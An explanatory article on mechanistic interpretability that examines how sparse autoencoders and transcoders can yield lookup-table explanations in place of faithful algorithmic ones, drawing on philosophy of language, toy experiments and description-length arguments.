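# How to tell whether a mechanistic explanation describes an algorithm or a list of memorized cases

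## What separates a list of cases from an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody designs the resulting procedure, so researchers look inside the network for parts that a person can understand one by one. A *decomposition* is a way of splitting the network's internal numbers into such parts, and an explanation describes the network's behaviour in terms of them.

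An explanation can match the network on every input anyone has checked and still be only a list of those inputs and their outputs. Such a list is useless for unchecked inputs, which are usually the ones people care about. An engineer who wonders whether a model will behave well in a new setting already has the logs from the old one. A correct account of the network's procedure would also predict its behavior in the new setting. It is hard to tell such an account from a list of cases when software has generated an explanation with thousands of parts.

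### The parts of a network and the tools for finding them

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer to work on. These numbers are the network's *activations*. The smallest unit of a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a fixed weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit) that function returns the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, uses a network of two ReLU neurons that computes the absolute value of a number exactly:

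$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

For $x = 3$ the first neuron outputs 3 and the second 0. For $x = -3$ it is the other way round.

Language models predict the next word or word fragment of a text. They contain neurons of this general kind in their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between positions in the text.

A *feature* is one unit of a decomposition, with a condition for being active and an effect when active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or included a picture of it, and it reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present. To see its effect,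 the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Features are hard to find because they may not correspond to individual neurons. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons through *superposition*, in which each feature is spread over several neurons that also help represent other features.

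A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. Its full set of features is its *dictionary*, which can have millions of entries. The average number of features active on an input is the L0, and a low L0 means high sparsity. A *transcoder* is also a trained sparse model, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. A transcoder is per-layer if each feature writes to one layer and cross-layer if a feature can write to all later layers.

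Olah thinks the field, himself included, underrated the step from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what the activations contain, and any readable set of features that accounts for them is a legitimate description of them. A transcoder models a computation, and it can produce the right output using a different method from the layer's.

Researchers build a *replacement model* by swapping some of a network's layers for their transcoders. For a single prompt, they can work out how strongly each active feature in the replacement model contributed to later features and to the output. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, with features as points and contributions as arrows. Because each graph describes only one prompt, it doesn't show whether the same features and arrows account for many others.

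### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a language small enough to show both kinds of explanation in full. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its hundred sentences is a name followed by a predicate, as in "John is happy". A theory of meaning for the language has to give the meaning of every sentence.

The obvious theory is a list of a hundred axioms, one per sentence. The alternative has an axiom for each name, an axiom for each predicate and a principle for combining them: a name followed by a predicate is true if the thing named has the property. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog essay, counts twenty-one axioms in this alternative. Other discussions give twenty, because the combining principle can be built into the predicate axioms, so that the axiom for "is sad" also covers putting a name in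 front of it. Either way, the theory yields the same hundred meanings as the list.

The hundred-axiom theory is a *catalogue explanation*, which handles inputs case by case and so grows with the number of cases covered. The twenty-one-axiom theory is an *algorithmic explanation*, in which a few reusable steps cover many inputs, including inputs that nobody used to find it. Adding an eleventh name requires ten new axioms in the catalogue but only one in the algorithmic explanation. With a hundred names and a hundred predicates, the catalogue needs 10,000 axioms and the algorithmic explanation needs 201. With only two names and two predicates, however, the catalogue is shorter, at four axioms against five. The two kinds differ in how their length grows as cases are added, so length on a small sample is a poor guide to which kind an explanation is.

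Two speakers of the language, one who fits the combining theory and one who fits the list, would agree about all hundred sentences, so testing what they understand can't distinguish them. Evans proposed distinguishing them by what causes their understanding. *Interpreting Images*, a philosophical chapter on how people understand pictures and sentences, sets out his proposal in detail. In the first speaker, a single internal state for "John" helps cause her understanding of all ten sentences about John, while the second speaker has a separate state for each sentence.

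This leads to observable differences in how the two speakers learn and forget. Suppose both have learned "Harry is sad" and "John is happy". The first speaker can then understand "Harry is happy" using the same states, even if she has never met that sentence, whereas the second has to learn it separately. If the first speaker loses her state for "John", she stops understanding all ten sentences that contain the name, while the second can lose any one sentence and keep the other ninety-nine.

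Patterns of loss can mislead, though, as the philosopher Martin Davies showed in 1987. He imagined a speaker whose brain stores the hundred axioms in separate compartments, arranged in a grid with a row for each of ten names and a column for each of ten predicates. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns, so blocking a row would make the speaker lose every sentence containing one name. An observer who went by the damage would wrongly credit this speaker with the combining theory rather than a list.

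Davies proposed testing revision as well as loss, by correcting the speaker about one sentence and seeing whether related sentences change with it. In the compartments, only the corrected entry changes. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this test settles the question, since someone might devise a version of the nutrient story for revision too. Researchers who switch off part of a neural network face a version of the same problem. If a group of related answers fails together, the network may compute those answers by a shared step, or it may store them separately in places that depend on the same component.

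### Two explanations that are always available

Every network has a catalogue explanation. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued this in 2023, after failing to explain fully how a language model recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. Their argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A *microfeature*, such as "the input is Michael Jordan", describes an input in highly specific terms, typically by picking out one example or a small cluster of closely related ones. A *macrofeature* describes an input in general terms and applies to many examples. Macrofeatures can help with new inputs if they are relevant to the task. "The first name is George" is a macrofeature of athletes' names, but it is little help in working out which sport an athlete plays.

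Take any finite set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and any neuron $n$. On that set the neuron's output is exactly

$$n(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} n(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[x = x_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x = x_i]$ equals 1 if the input is $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. For any input in the set, all the terms but one vanish, and the remaining term is the neuron's actual output. Each indicator is a microfeature. A neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James and 1 on Aaron Judge is, on this reading, 3 times "the input is LeBron James" plus 1 times "the input is Aaron Judge" and so on. The output of a layer has the same form, and so does the output of the whole network. Every neuron is a lookup table, and the network is a sum of lookup tables.

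The argument makes no assumption about how the network works, so it applies just as well to a network that memorizes nothing. The absolute-value network, restricted to four inputs, becomes this table:

| Input | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second neuron, ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table is exact for the inputs it lists, but it has no entry for the input 3, for which the sum above gives 0 while the network outputs 3. Adding rows or columns would cover more inputs, but the same problem would remain for inputs outside the larger table. Google DeepMind's team points out that one could make a similar table for a classifier of handwritten digits by restricting its inputs to the 70,000 images in the standard MNIST collection, or to 280,000 cropped versions of them.

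In networks that generalize, some of the tables can be replaced by a shorter description. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might have high entries for exactly those images with a vertical edge on the left-hand side. "There is a vertical edge on the left" then replaces tens of thousands of entries and also covers images outside the collection. The team argues that no such replacement exists for a pure memorization task, which it defines as one where past examples give no help with new ones beyond showing how common each answer is. A relevant macrofeature would give more help than that, so the definition rules it out. A working lookup table therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorized or generalized. Finding out requires checking whether a shorter description would work as well.

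Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss another explanation that is always available: the full computational trace, a record of every intermediate value the network computes between an input and its output. The trace is also a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They rate it against virtues drawn from the philosophy of science, and it does well on several. It identifies causes step by step, and it is accurate, consistent and falsifiable. But it isn't simple, because it compresses nothing. It also treats each input independently and predicts nothing new, since the only way to get the trace for a new input is to run the network on it.

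Some natural requirements for an explanation don't rule out a list of cases. A bare table of inputs and outputs matches the network's outputs, and the trace perfectly matches its intermediate values too.

A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), calls the first requirement behavioural faithfulness and contrasts it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's internal mechanism. Its formal definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the activations given by the explanation to closely match the network's own, layer by layer, over some distribution of data. If the definition is taken literally and the data are finite, the neuron-by-neuron lookup table also meets it, because the table's entries are the network's own activations. The table fails the paper's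 further requirement that the causal structure match at each stage. Causal structure concerns what would happen if an input or an intermediate value were different, and a table of observed values has no entries for that.

So matching outputs cannot show whether an explanation describes an algorithm or a list of cases. Ned Block described the extreme case in 1981, a machine that imitates intelligent conversation using an enormous table of inputs and outputs. The same difficulty arises between two algorithmic explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and published explanations that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

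### Whether the network memorizes and whether the explanation does

"Memorization" can refer to the network or to the explanation, and discussions often run the two together. A network memorizes if it stores answers for particular inputs. An explanation memorizes if it is a catalogue. Either can be true without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Catalogue explanation | Algorithmic explanation |
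|---|---|---|
| Network uses reusable steps | Wrong: the list conceals a procedure | Right, provided the steps are the network's own |
| Network looks answers up | Right: there is little else to find | Wrong: the procedure exists only in the explanation |

A list of cases is the wrong explanation only when the network uses a general method. Olah produced an example in which a transcoder learned a datapoint feature, one that fires on a particular input and writes out the answer for it, although the underlying network handled that input like any other. When the network does look answers up, a list is the correct explanation. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If a network has stored both facts separately, a good explanation of it will have an entry for each. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that networks may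 have memorized some answers, or may rely on collections of faulty heuristics, but they also cite cases in which researchers have found genuine algorithms.

The mistake in the bottom right corner, describing an algorithm that the system doesn't have, gets less attention and may do more harm. An observer of Davies's compartments makes it when the row-and-column damage leads him to a theory of names and predicates. In a network, the macrofeature "the first name is George" stays readable throughout the part of the model that looks up athletes' sports, so one could easily build an explanation around it, though it contributes almost nothing to the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to three studies, published between 2021 and 2024, which found that plausible explanations of networks can be incomplete or, in the worst case, correspond to nothing inside the model. Researchers hope to find a tidy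 procedure, so they have less reason to be suspicious of one than of a list ten thousand entries long. An invented algorithm also gives them a confident prediction for a new input, whereas someone with a list can at least see that the input isn't on it.

A single network can move from the bottom row to the top one during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe *grokking*, in which a network apparently only memorizes its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to answer unseen ones correctly, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall. The network can answer the training examples correctly both before and after this change. An algorithm that describes the finished network would therefore also fit the earlier network's answers on the training data, but it would be a false account of how the earlier network worked.

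A single network can use both algorithms and memorized cases. To form English plurals, a model can add an "s" to most nouns but still needs a stored answer for "child". Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models use memorized fragments, shallow heuristics and more compact mechanisms side by side. It therefore makes sense to ask about one behaviour at a time, and even then the explanation may have to include both an algorithm and a list of cases.

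### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah sorts the common worries about SAEs and transcoders into two groups. The first concerns *mechanistic faithfulness*, which means computing the output by the same steps as the network, not only matching its output. The second concerns simplicity, or whether an explanation with the right steps is in the simplest form available. For example, a network might represent a continuous quantity along a curve, and a decomposition might approximate that curve with many separate features. That description might have no serious errors but still be longer than necessary.

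Olah considers faithfulness the more serious concern, because an unfaithful explanation gives people false beliefs, while a lack of simplicity makes a network harder to understand. He adds that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree and that many complaints involve both properties. Each transcoder has to predict its layer's true output in a single step, which leaves much less room for a different method than matching only the network's final output would. Olah compares this to sorting. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but if they had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

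The cases already described show that an explanation can have one of the two properties, faithfulness and simplicity, without the other. The computational trace is perfectly faithful but not simple. An invented algorithm for a network that looks answers up is simple but doesn't describe what the network does. A catalogue of cases usually lacks both properties when the network uses reusable steps, because it is longer than necessary and reaches the answers by a different route. When the network stores its answers separately, a catalogue may be both faithful and as simple as possible. The length of an explanation is therefore not enough to show which of these cases applies.

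Researchers have proposed measuring an explanation's simplicity by its *description length*, the number of bits needed to state the explanation and any dictionary it relies on. A false explanation can be very short, so this test also needs a measure of accuracy. Even then, it does not check the explanation's steps.

Proof length bears on both the simplicity and the faithfulness of an explanation. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy, then measure how much computation the program takes and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. A short computation is a sign that the explanation is simple. Shortcuts in the proof give a tight bound only if they hold for the network's actual weights, so a tight bound from a short computation is a sign that the explanation is also faithful.

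Three further tests check faithfulness. The first tests the explanation's predictions on *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are of a kind that was absent or rare in the data used to fit the explanation. A list of cases has no entries for them, and a wrong algorithm may well give wrong answers. The second compares derivatives, using the *Jacobian* of a layer, a table of how each output changes with each input. Two mechanisms that agree on an input can still respond differently to a small change in it. In the third, researchers remove or weaken a part of the network (*ablation*) or alter an intermediate value, then check whether the explanation predicts the result.

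Controls test the method that produced the explanation. If a method finds an equally neat algorithm in a network with random weights, the neat algorithms it finds in other networks are weak evidence of how those networks work. Researchers can check faithfulness more directly on hand-built networks, because they know the correct steps in advance.

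## How sparse decompositions come to memorize examples

Training a transcoder means minimizing a single number, the loss, averaged over the training inputs:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + s \cdot \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The setting $s$ fixes how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Neither the sparsity term nor the accuracy term depends on how the network gets from input to output. If an entry for one input gives the right answer with fewer active features than the network's own steps need, training favours the entry. This happens in experiments on two small networks whose steps are known. In the first, a transcoder memorizes an input that recurs in its training data. In the second, a transcoder replaces a two-step computation with a table.

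### A repeated input in the absolute-value network

Olah extended the absolute-value network from a single number to a list of numbers $x = (x_1, x_2, \dots)$, with a pair of neurons, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, for each coordinate. One feature for each neuron would therefore be a perfect solution for a transcoder of this network.

For the training data, Olah set each coordinate to a random number between −1 and 1 with a fixed probability, and to 0 otherwise. His sparsity penalty applied tanh to the activations. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total approximates the number of active features. With this data and penalty, the transcoder learned almost exactly the expected features.

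He then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with one fixed input:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

The network has no special treatment of $p$. The neurons $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_3)$ each output 1 on it, as they would on any input with a 1 in their position, and all the other neurons output 0. But when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

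$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $p \cdot x$ is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$. On $p$ the ReLU gives $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$, so the feature outputs $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, the correct answer. On other inputs it is active only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2.5. Even when all three are nonzero, the sum of random values exceeds 2.5 in about one in 384 inputs, so the extra feature is a datapoint feature.

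The transcoder still needs features for the first three coordinates, because they also occur in other inputs. Olah found such features, but with their input weights rotated so that they stay off on $p$. Memorizing $p$ can therefore also distort the transcoder's account of ordinary inputs. For example, a feature that computed $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$ would give 0 on $p$ and the right value whenever $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero. But for $x_1 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 0.6$ and $x_3 = 0$, it would give 0.5, while the network's neuron gives 0.8.

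To detect datapoint features, Olah compared what a feature $f$ contributes to the output on $p$, written $y_f(p)$, with what a feature for a single coordinate would contribute:

$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\left( y_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j = 1,2,3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j \right)$$

The vector $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The datapoint feature contributes $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, so its score is $3/\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73. A faithful feature for the first coordinate contributes $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, which gives $1/\sqrt{3} - 1$. This is negative, so its score is 0. The score for the whole transcoder is the sum of its features' scores. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing $p$ in advance, so it can't be used to find unknown datapoint features in a language model.

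### What the datapoint feature saves

On $p$, the faithful solution has three active features and the datapoint solution has one. The two have the same number on every other input. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the training data, the datapoint solution therefore averages $2r$ fewer active features per input, which is 0.10 fewer at 5% repetition.

The rival solution predicts the output nearly as well, so even this small saving can decide between them. The saving lowers the loss by about $s \times 2r$, which depends only on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. Repeating $p$ in 1% of the data with five times the pressure therefore lowers the loss as much as repeating it in 5% at the original pressure. Olah varied both settings and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed. He chose 5% for his main example because memorization was marginal there, so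 5% is not a general threshold.

Language models offer larger potential savings because more features are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on Anthropic's models, and the largest one for a small 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token (a word or word fragment). If a single feature could replace all 88, it would save 87 on each occurrence. An input that made up about 0.1% of the data would then save as much on average as Olah's did at 5%. A single feature is unlikely to replace all 88, since it would have to reproduce the outputs of many layers at once. But the count suggests that an input with many active features needs far less repetition than $p$ did.

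Olah presents the work as very preliminary. The experiment used one toy network with one repeated point, so it doesn't show how common datapoint features are in practice. Adding a penalty for mismatched derivatives largely removed the datapoint feature in this example.

### A two-step network explained in one step

Repetition isn't always necessary. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network whose inputs all occur equally often, and a cross-layer transcoder still learned a table for it. The network computes

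$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

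If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| XORs that are true | Number of inputs | e + f + g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both layers read from and add to the *residual stream*, a shared list of values in which each of the nine quantities has its own place.

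Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. First-layer features can write to the output of either layer, but second-layer features can write only to the second. With enough sparsity pressure, the transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight features from the first layer and none from the second.

These eight features form a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they set the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. An input that makes the expression true activates one feature, and any other input activates two or three.

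When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, and $d = -1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1 in the network, and the second layer computes $2 - 1 = 1$. In the transcoder, one feature writes the values of $e$ and $g$ and also writes $i = 1$ directly. If we erase $e$ between the two layers, the network's second layer receives a total of 1 and outputs 0, but in the transcoder $i$ stays at 1 because the feature has already written it. The transcoder therefore gives the right values for $e$ and $g$ but misrepresents how they affect $i$.

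A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network didn't have this problem. Its second-layer features could read the residual stream but had to produce the second layer's output themselves, and they learned to read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Both transcoders reconstructed the outputs perfectly, so reconstruction error could not have distinguished them.

The network's small size matters for the result. The same design can compute $n$ XORs joined by AND with $2n + 1$ neurons, while a table with one feature for each true case needs $2^n$ features. For two XORs, that is four features compared with five neurons, but for ten XORs it is 1,024 compared with 21. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible with many inputs, which would make a transcoder more likely to represent the real steps. Readers disagreed about whether the shortcut matters if it still gives correct answers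 on new inputs, such as numbers other than +1 and −1.

### Why writing to more layers costs so little

The cross-layer transcoder learned the table because its loss penalizes active features but not the size of the dictionary. Thousands of narrow features don't increase the loss as long as few of them are active at a time. (The lack of a penalty on dictionary size also permits feature splitting, in which a large dictionary divides one general feature into many specific ones.) A table can therefore have a low loss even if it would be very long when written out.

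Cross-layer transcoders add a second discount. Each feature has a separate *decoder* for every layer it can write to, a vector that gives the feature's effect on that layer's output. In the recipe of Ameisen and colleagues, which most later work follows, a feature with activation $a$ incurs the penalty

$$\lambda \tanh(c \cdot \lVert W \rVert \cdot a),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings and $W$ is the single long vector made by joining all the feature's decoders end to end. By Pythagoras' theorem, $N$ decoders of length 1 joined in this way have length $\sqrt{N}$. If a separate feature wrote to each layer instead, the lengths would add up to $N$.

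| Layers written to | Joined length, one feature | Total length, one feature per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 |

Tanh further reduces the penalty for adding a decoder to an existing feature, relative to adding a new feature. Suppose that $c$ and $a$ are both 1, and leave out the common factor $\lambda$. A feature with one decoder has a penalty of $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. A second decoder raises this to $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$, an increase of 0.13, whereas a second feature would add another 0.76. In the Boolean network, the transcoder could produce the second layer's output by extending features that were already active or by activating new ones, and extending them added much less to the penalty.

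Some transcoders use a TopK rule instead of a penalty. The rule keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores and sets the others to zero, so a feature isn't penalized for having more decoders. Extra decoders may even help a feature make the top $k$. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score a feature by its activation times the length of its joined decoders, so writing to more layers raises its score.

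The discount is useful because several successive layers of a language model often strengthen the same feature, and a per-layer transcoder lists that feature again at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. In their example graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one.

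They also noticed that in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The merger left these interactions out of the cross-layer graph. If the underlying model does have them, they write, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it. A repeated feature and a skipped step look the same in the finished graph, since both appear as one early feature that writes to later layers.

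Lange and colleagues propose a criterion for distinguishing amplification from a two-step computation. If successive layers only amplify a feature, they all write in roughly the same direction, and the behaviour should survive when researchers cut the link between the layers. If an early layer writes in a different direction and a later layer turns that output into something new, the computation has two steps, and cutting the link should break the behaviour, as it does in the Boolean network.

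### Signs of the same effect in language models

Nobody fully knows the steps a language model carries out, so the evidence from language models is indirect. If early features replace later ones, a cross-layer transcoder should have many active features in early layers and few in late layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active. Layer 0 of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoder had similar numbers in all layers.

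The comparison is fair because the researchers trained all the per-layer transcoders jointly on a summed loss, so these transcoders could also use more features on some layers than on others. If the early layers of GPT-2 simply needed more features, the per-layer transcoders' L0 should have been uneven too.

Their second test used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They built attribution graphs for a mix of memorized passages, prompts written for the test and ordinary sentences from the internet, then added up, layer by layer, how much the features contributed directly to the top prediction. The text gives 60 prompts, but the caption of the results figure gives 45. With per-layer transcoders, the running total rose in a roughly straight line from the first layer to the last. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

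This second result is weaker evidence than the first. Different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder, so differences in training may explain part of the result. A cross-layer transcoder is also supposed to move repeated features to the earliest layer where they appear, so some shift towards early layers would occur even if it skipped nothing. The researchers describe the evidence as indirect and note that in any particular case the cross-layer account could be right, and the per-layer transcoder could be adding intermediate steps that the model doesn't perform.

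The results are more complicated in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their method keeps exactly 360 features active per token, an average of ten per layer, but how they are divided among the layers is learned during training. The middle layers received the most features, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, and the last layer received 0.90. When the researchers instead gave every layer exactly ten, the middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct, with over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Much of the unevenness therefore reflects real differences in how hard the layers are to reconstruct.

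The two ends of the network don't fit that explanation. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features, nearly as many as the peak, although the first few layers were easy to reconstruct. The last layers received few, although most of them were moderately hard. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both to early features that write to later layers while adding little to the total number of active features, and cite the work on GPT-2. A transcoder trained with a penalty instead of a fixed total showed a similar pattern across layers, but the number of active features varied much more, from 1.35 in one layer to 28.49 in another.

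Narrow features also appear in published attribution graphs, which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed in August 2025. In one study of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, researchers found a feature that was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and that promoted larger numbers. Earlier work with other methods had given a less fragmented account of the same behaviour. The reviewers consider the narrowness a likely consequence of training for sparsity. They describe a similar contrast for addition. Other researchers found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, while attribution graphs contained "lookup table features" for combinations of inputs.

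### Proposed fixes and what happened when people tried them

Lange and colleagues listed several remedies but had not tested any when they described their results. They thought the most promising was to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of the length of the concatenated vector. The penalty for writing to $N$ layers would then be about $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$, the same as for using a separate feature in each layer.

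Jakob Hansen, who was training cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, replied that he had tried this change. It made little difference to how unevenly L0 was spread across layers. Decoder lengths varied more than before, which made it harder to choose the setting inside the tanh. Hansen suggested that adding a term to penalize decoder lengths directly might help. His report was informal, without published figures, and it measured only L0, so it doesn't show whether the transcoders skipped fewer steps.

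The tanh may be part of the reason for the disappointing result. In the example above, adding the lengths of two decoders gives $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. The second decoder now adds 0.20 to the penalty instead of 0.13, but a new feature still adds 0.76. Since tanh never exceeds 1, no feature can add more than $\lambda$, however many layers it writes to. The change would make an extra decoder add as much to the penalty as a new feature only if each decoder had its own tanh or if activations stayed so small that tanh was nearly linear.

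Another proposal was to penalize large differences in L0 between layers. This risks giving spurious features to a layer that does little. Zhuo and colleagues trained an extreme version for a different purpose, a transcoder with exactly ten active features in every layer. It left 27.64% of the variance unexplained, against 27.07% when training could distribute the active features freely across layers, so requiring equal counts reduced accuracy only slightly on average. Equal counts do not guarantee faithfulness, though, because a first-layer feature can still produce the second layer's output while ten second-layer features are active for other reasons.

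Lange and colleagues also suggested letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers per feature would require 400 sets of decoders, compared with 3,240 for a full cross-layer transcoder. The limit would prevent the longest jumps and greatly reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip a step within its five layers. Lindsey and colleagues had already listed such a limit as an open question because it would take less compute. A final suggestion was to reward features whose activations track those of the network's own neurons.

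The usual training recipes still include the discount. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, follows Anthropic's training recommendations, and Zhuo and colleagues describe scoring features by their joined decoders as common practice. Anyone who downloads a cross-layer transcoder should assume that its training favoured shortcuts unless its makers say otherwise.

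### Warning signs in a finished decomposition

A high completeness score does not rule out memorization. Researchers often report a replacement score, which is the share of the input's influence on the prediction that passes only through features and not through reconstruction error terms. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The transcoder for the Boolean network would get the maximum score of 1, because it reconstructs everything perfectly and so has no error terms, even though it skips the second layer altogether.

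The L0 of each layer is more informative, and anyone with the transcoder can measure it. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking metrics layer by layer during training. The Qwen results show that an uneven profile can't be interpreted without a baseline. Suitable baselines are per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same model, or the reconstruction error of each layer when all layers have the same number of active features. If early layers have far more active features than expected from the baseline and late layers have far fewer, this suggests that early features are replacing computation that the model does in later layers. The strongest evidence is a layer that has almost no active features even though ablating its neurons affects the model's output.

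In an attribution graph, the corresponding sign of memorization is arrows that run straight from the first one or two layers to the answer on a task that seems to need intermediate steps. One check is to compare the graph with one made for the same prompt using per-layer transcoders. When Lange and colleagues did this for a passage of the MIT software licence, one graph suggested pure memorization and the other suggested mostly general grammar. Such a disagreement shows that at least one graph is misleading, but it doesn't show which one.

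A single feature shows signs of memorization when it is active on one passage and almost nowhere else, and promotes exactly that passage's continuation. The next check is how often the passage occurs in the transcoder's training data, which may differ from the network's. Olah's result suggests retraining the transcoder with the duplicates removed or with less sparsity pressure. If the feature disappears and the general features reconstruct the passage equally well, the feature probably came from the transcoder's training and not from the network.

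## Counting the bits a decomposition needs

A transcoder's training loss leaves out the size of the dictionary, so a long table of memorized cases can have a low loss. Description length includes that size because it counts every bit needed to state the explanation.

### The minimum description length principle

In 1978 Rissanen proposed choosing, among competing models of some data, the one that allows the shortest complete statement of the data. This is the *minimum description length* principle. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form:

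$$L(\text{data}; M) = L(M) + L(\text{data} \mid M)$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model, and $L(\text{data} \mid M)$ is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. Specifying one of $n$ equally likely items takes $\log_2 n$ bits.

Evans's language of a hundred sentences shows how the count works. Suppose a name can refer to any of ten people and a predicate to any of ten properties, so that a sentence has one of 100 possible meanings. Stating one meaning takes 6.6 bits, so the list of a hundred axioms takes 664. The combining theory needs 3.3 bits for each of the ten names and ten predicates, or 66 in all, plus the bits for the combining principle. If the principle takes 20 bits, the total is 86. With only two names and two predicates, the list is shorter, at 27 bits against 33 for the theory.

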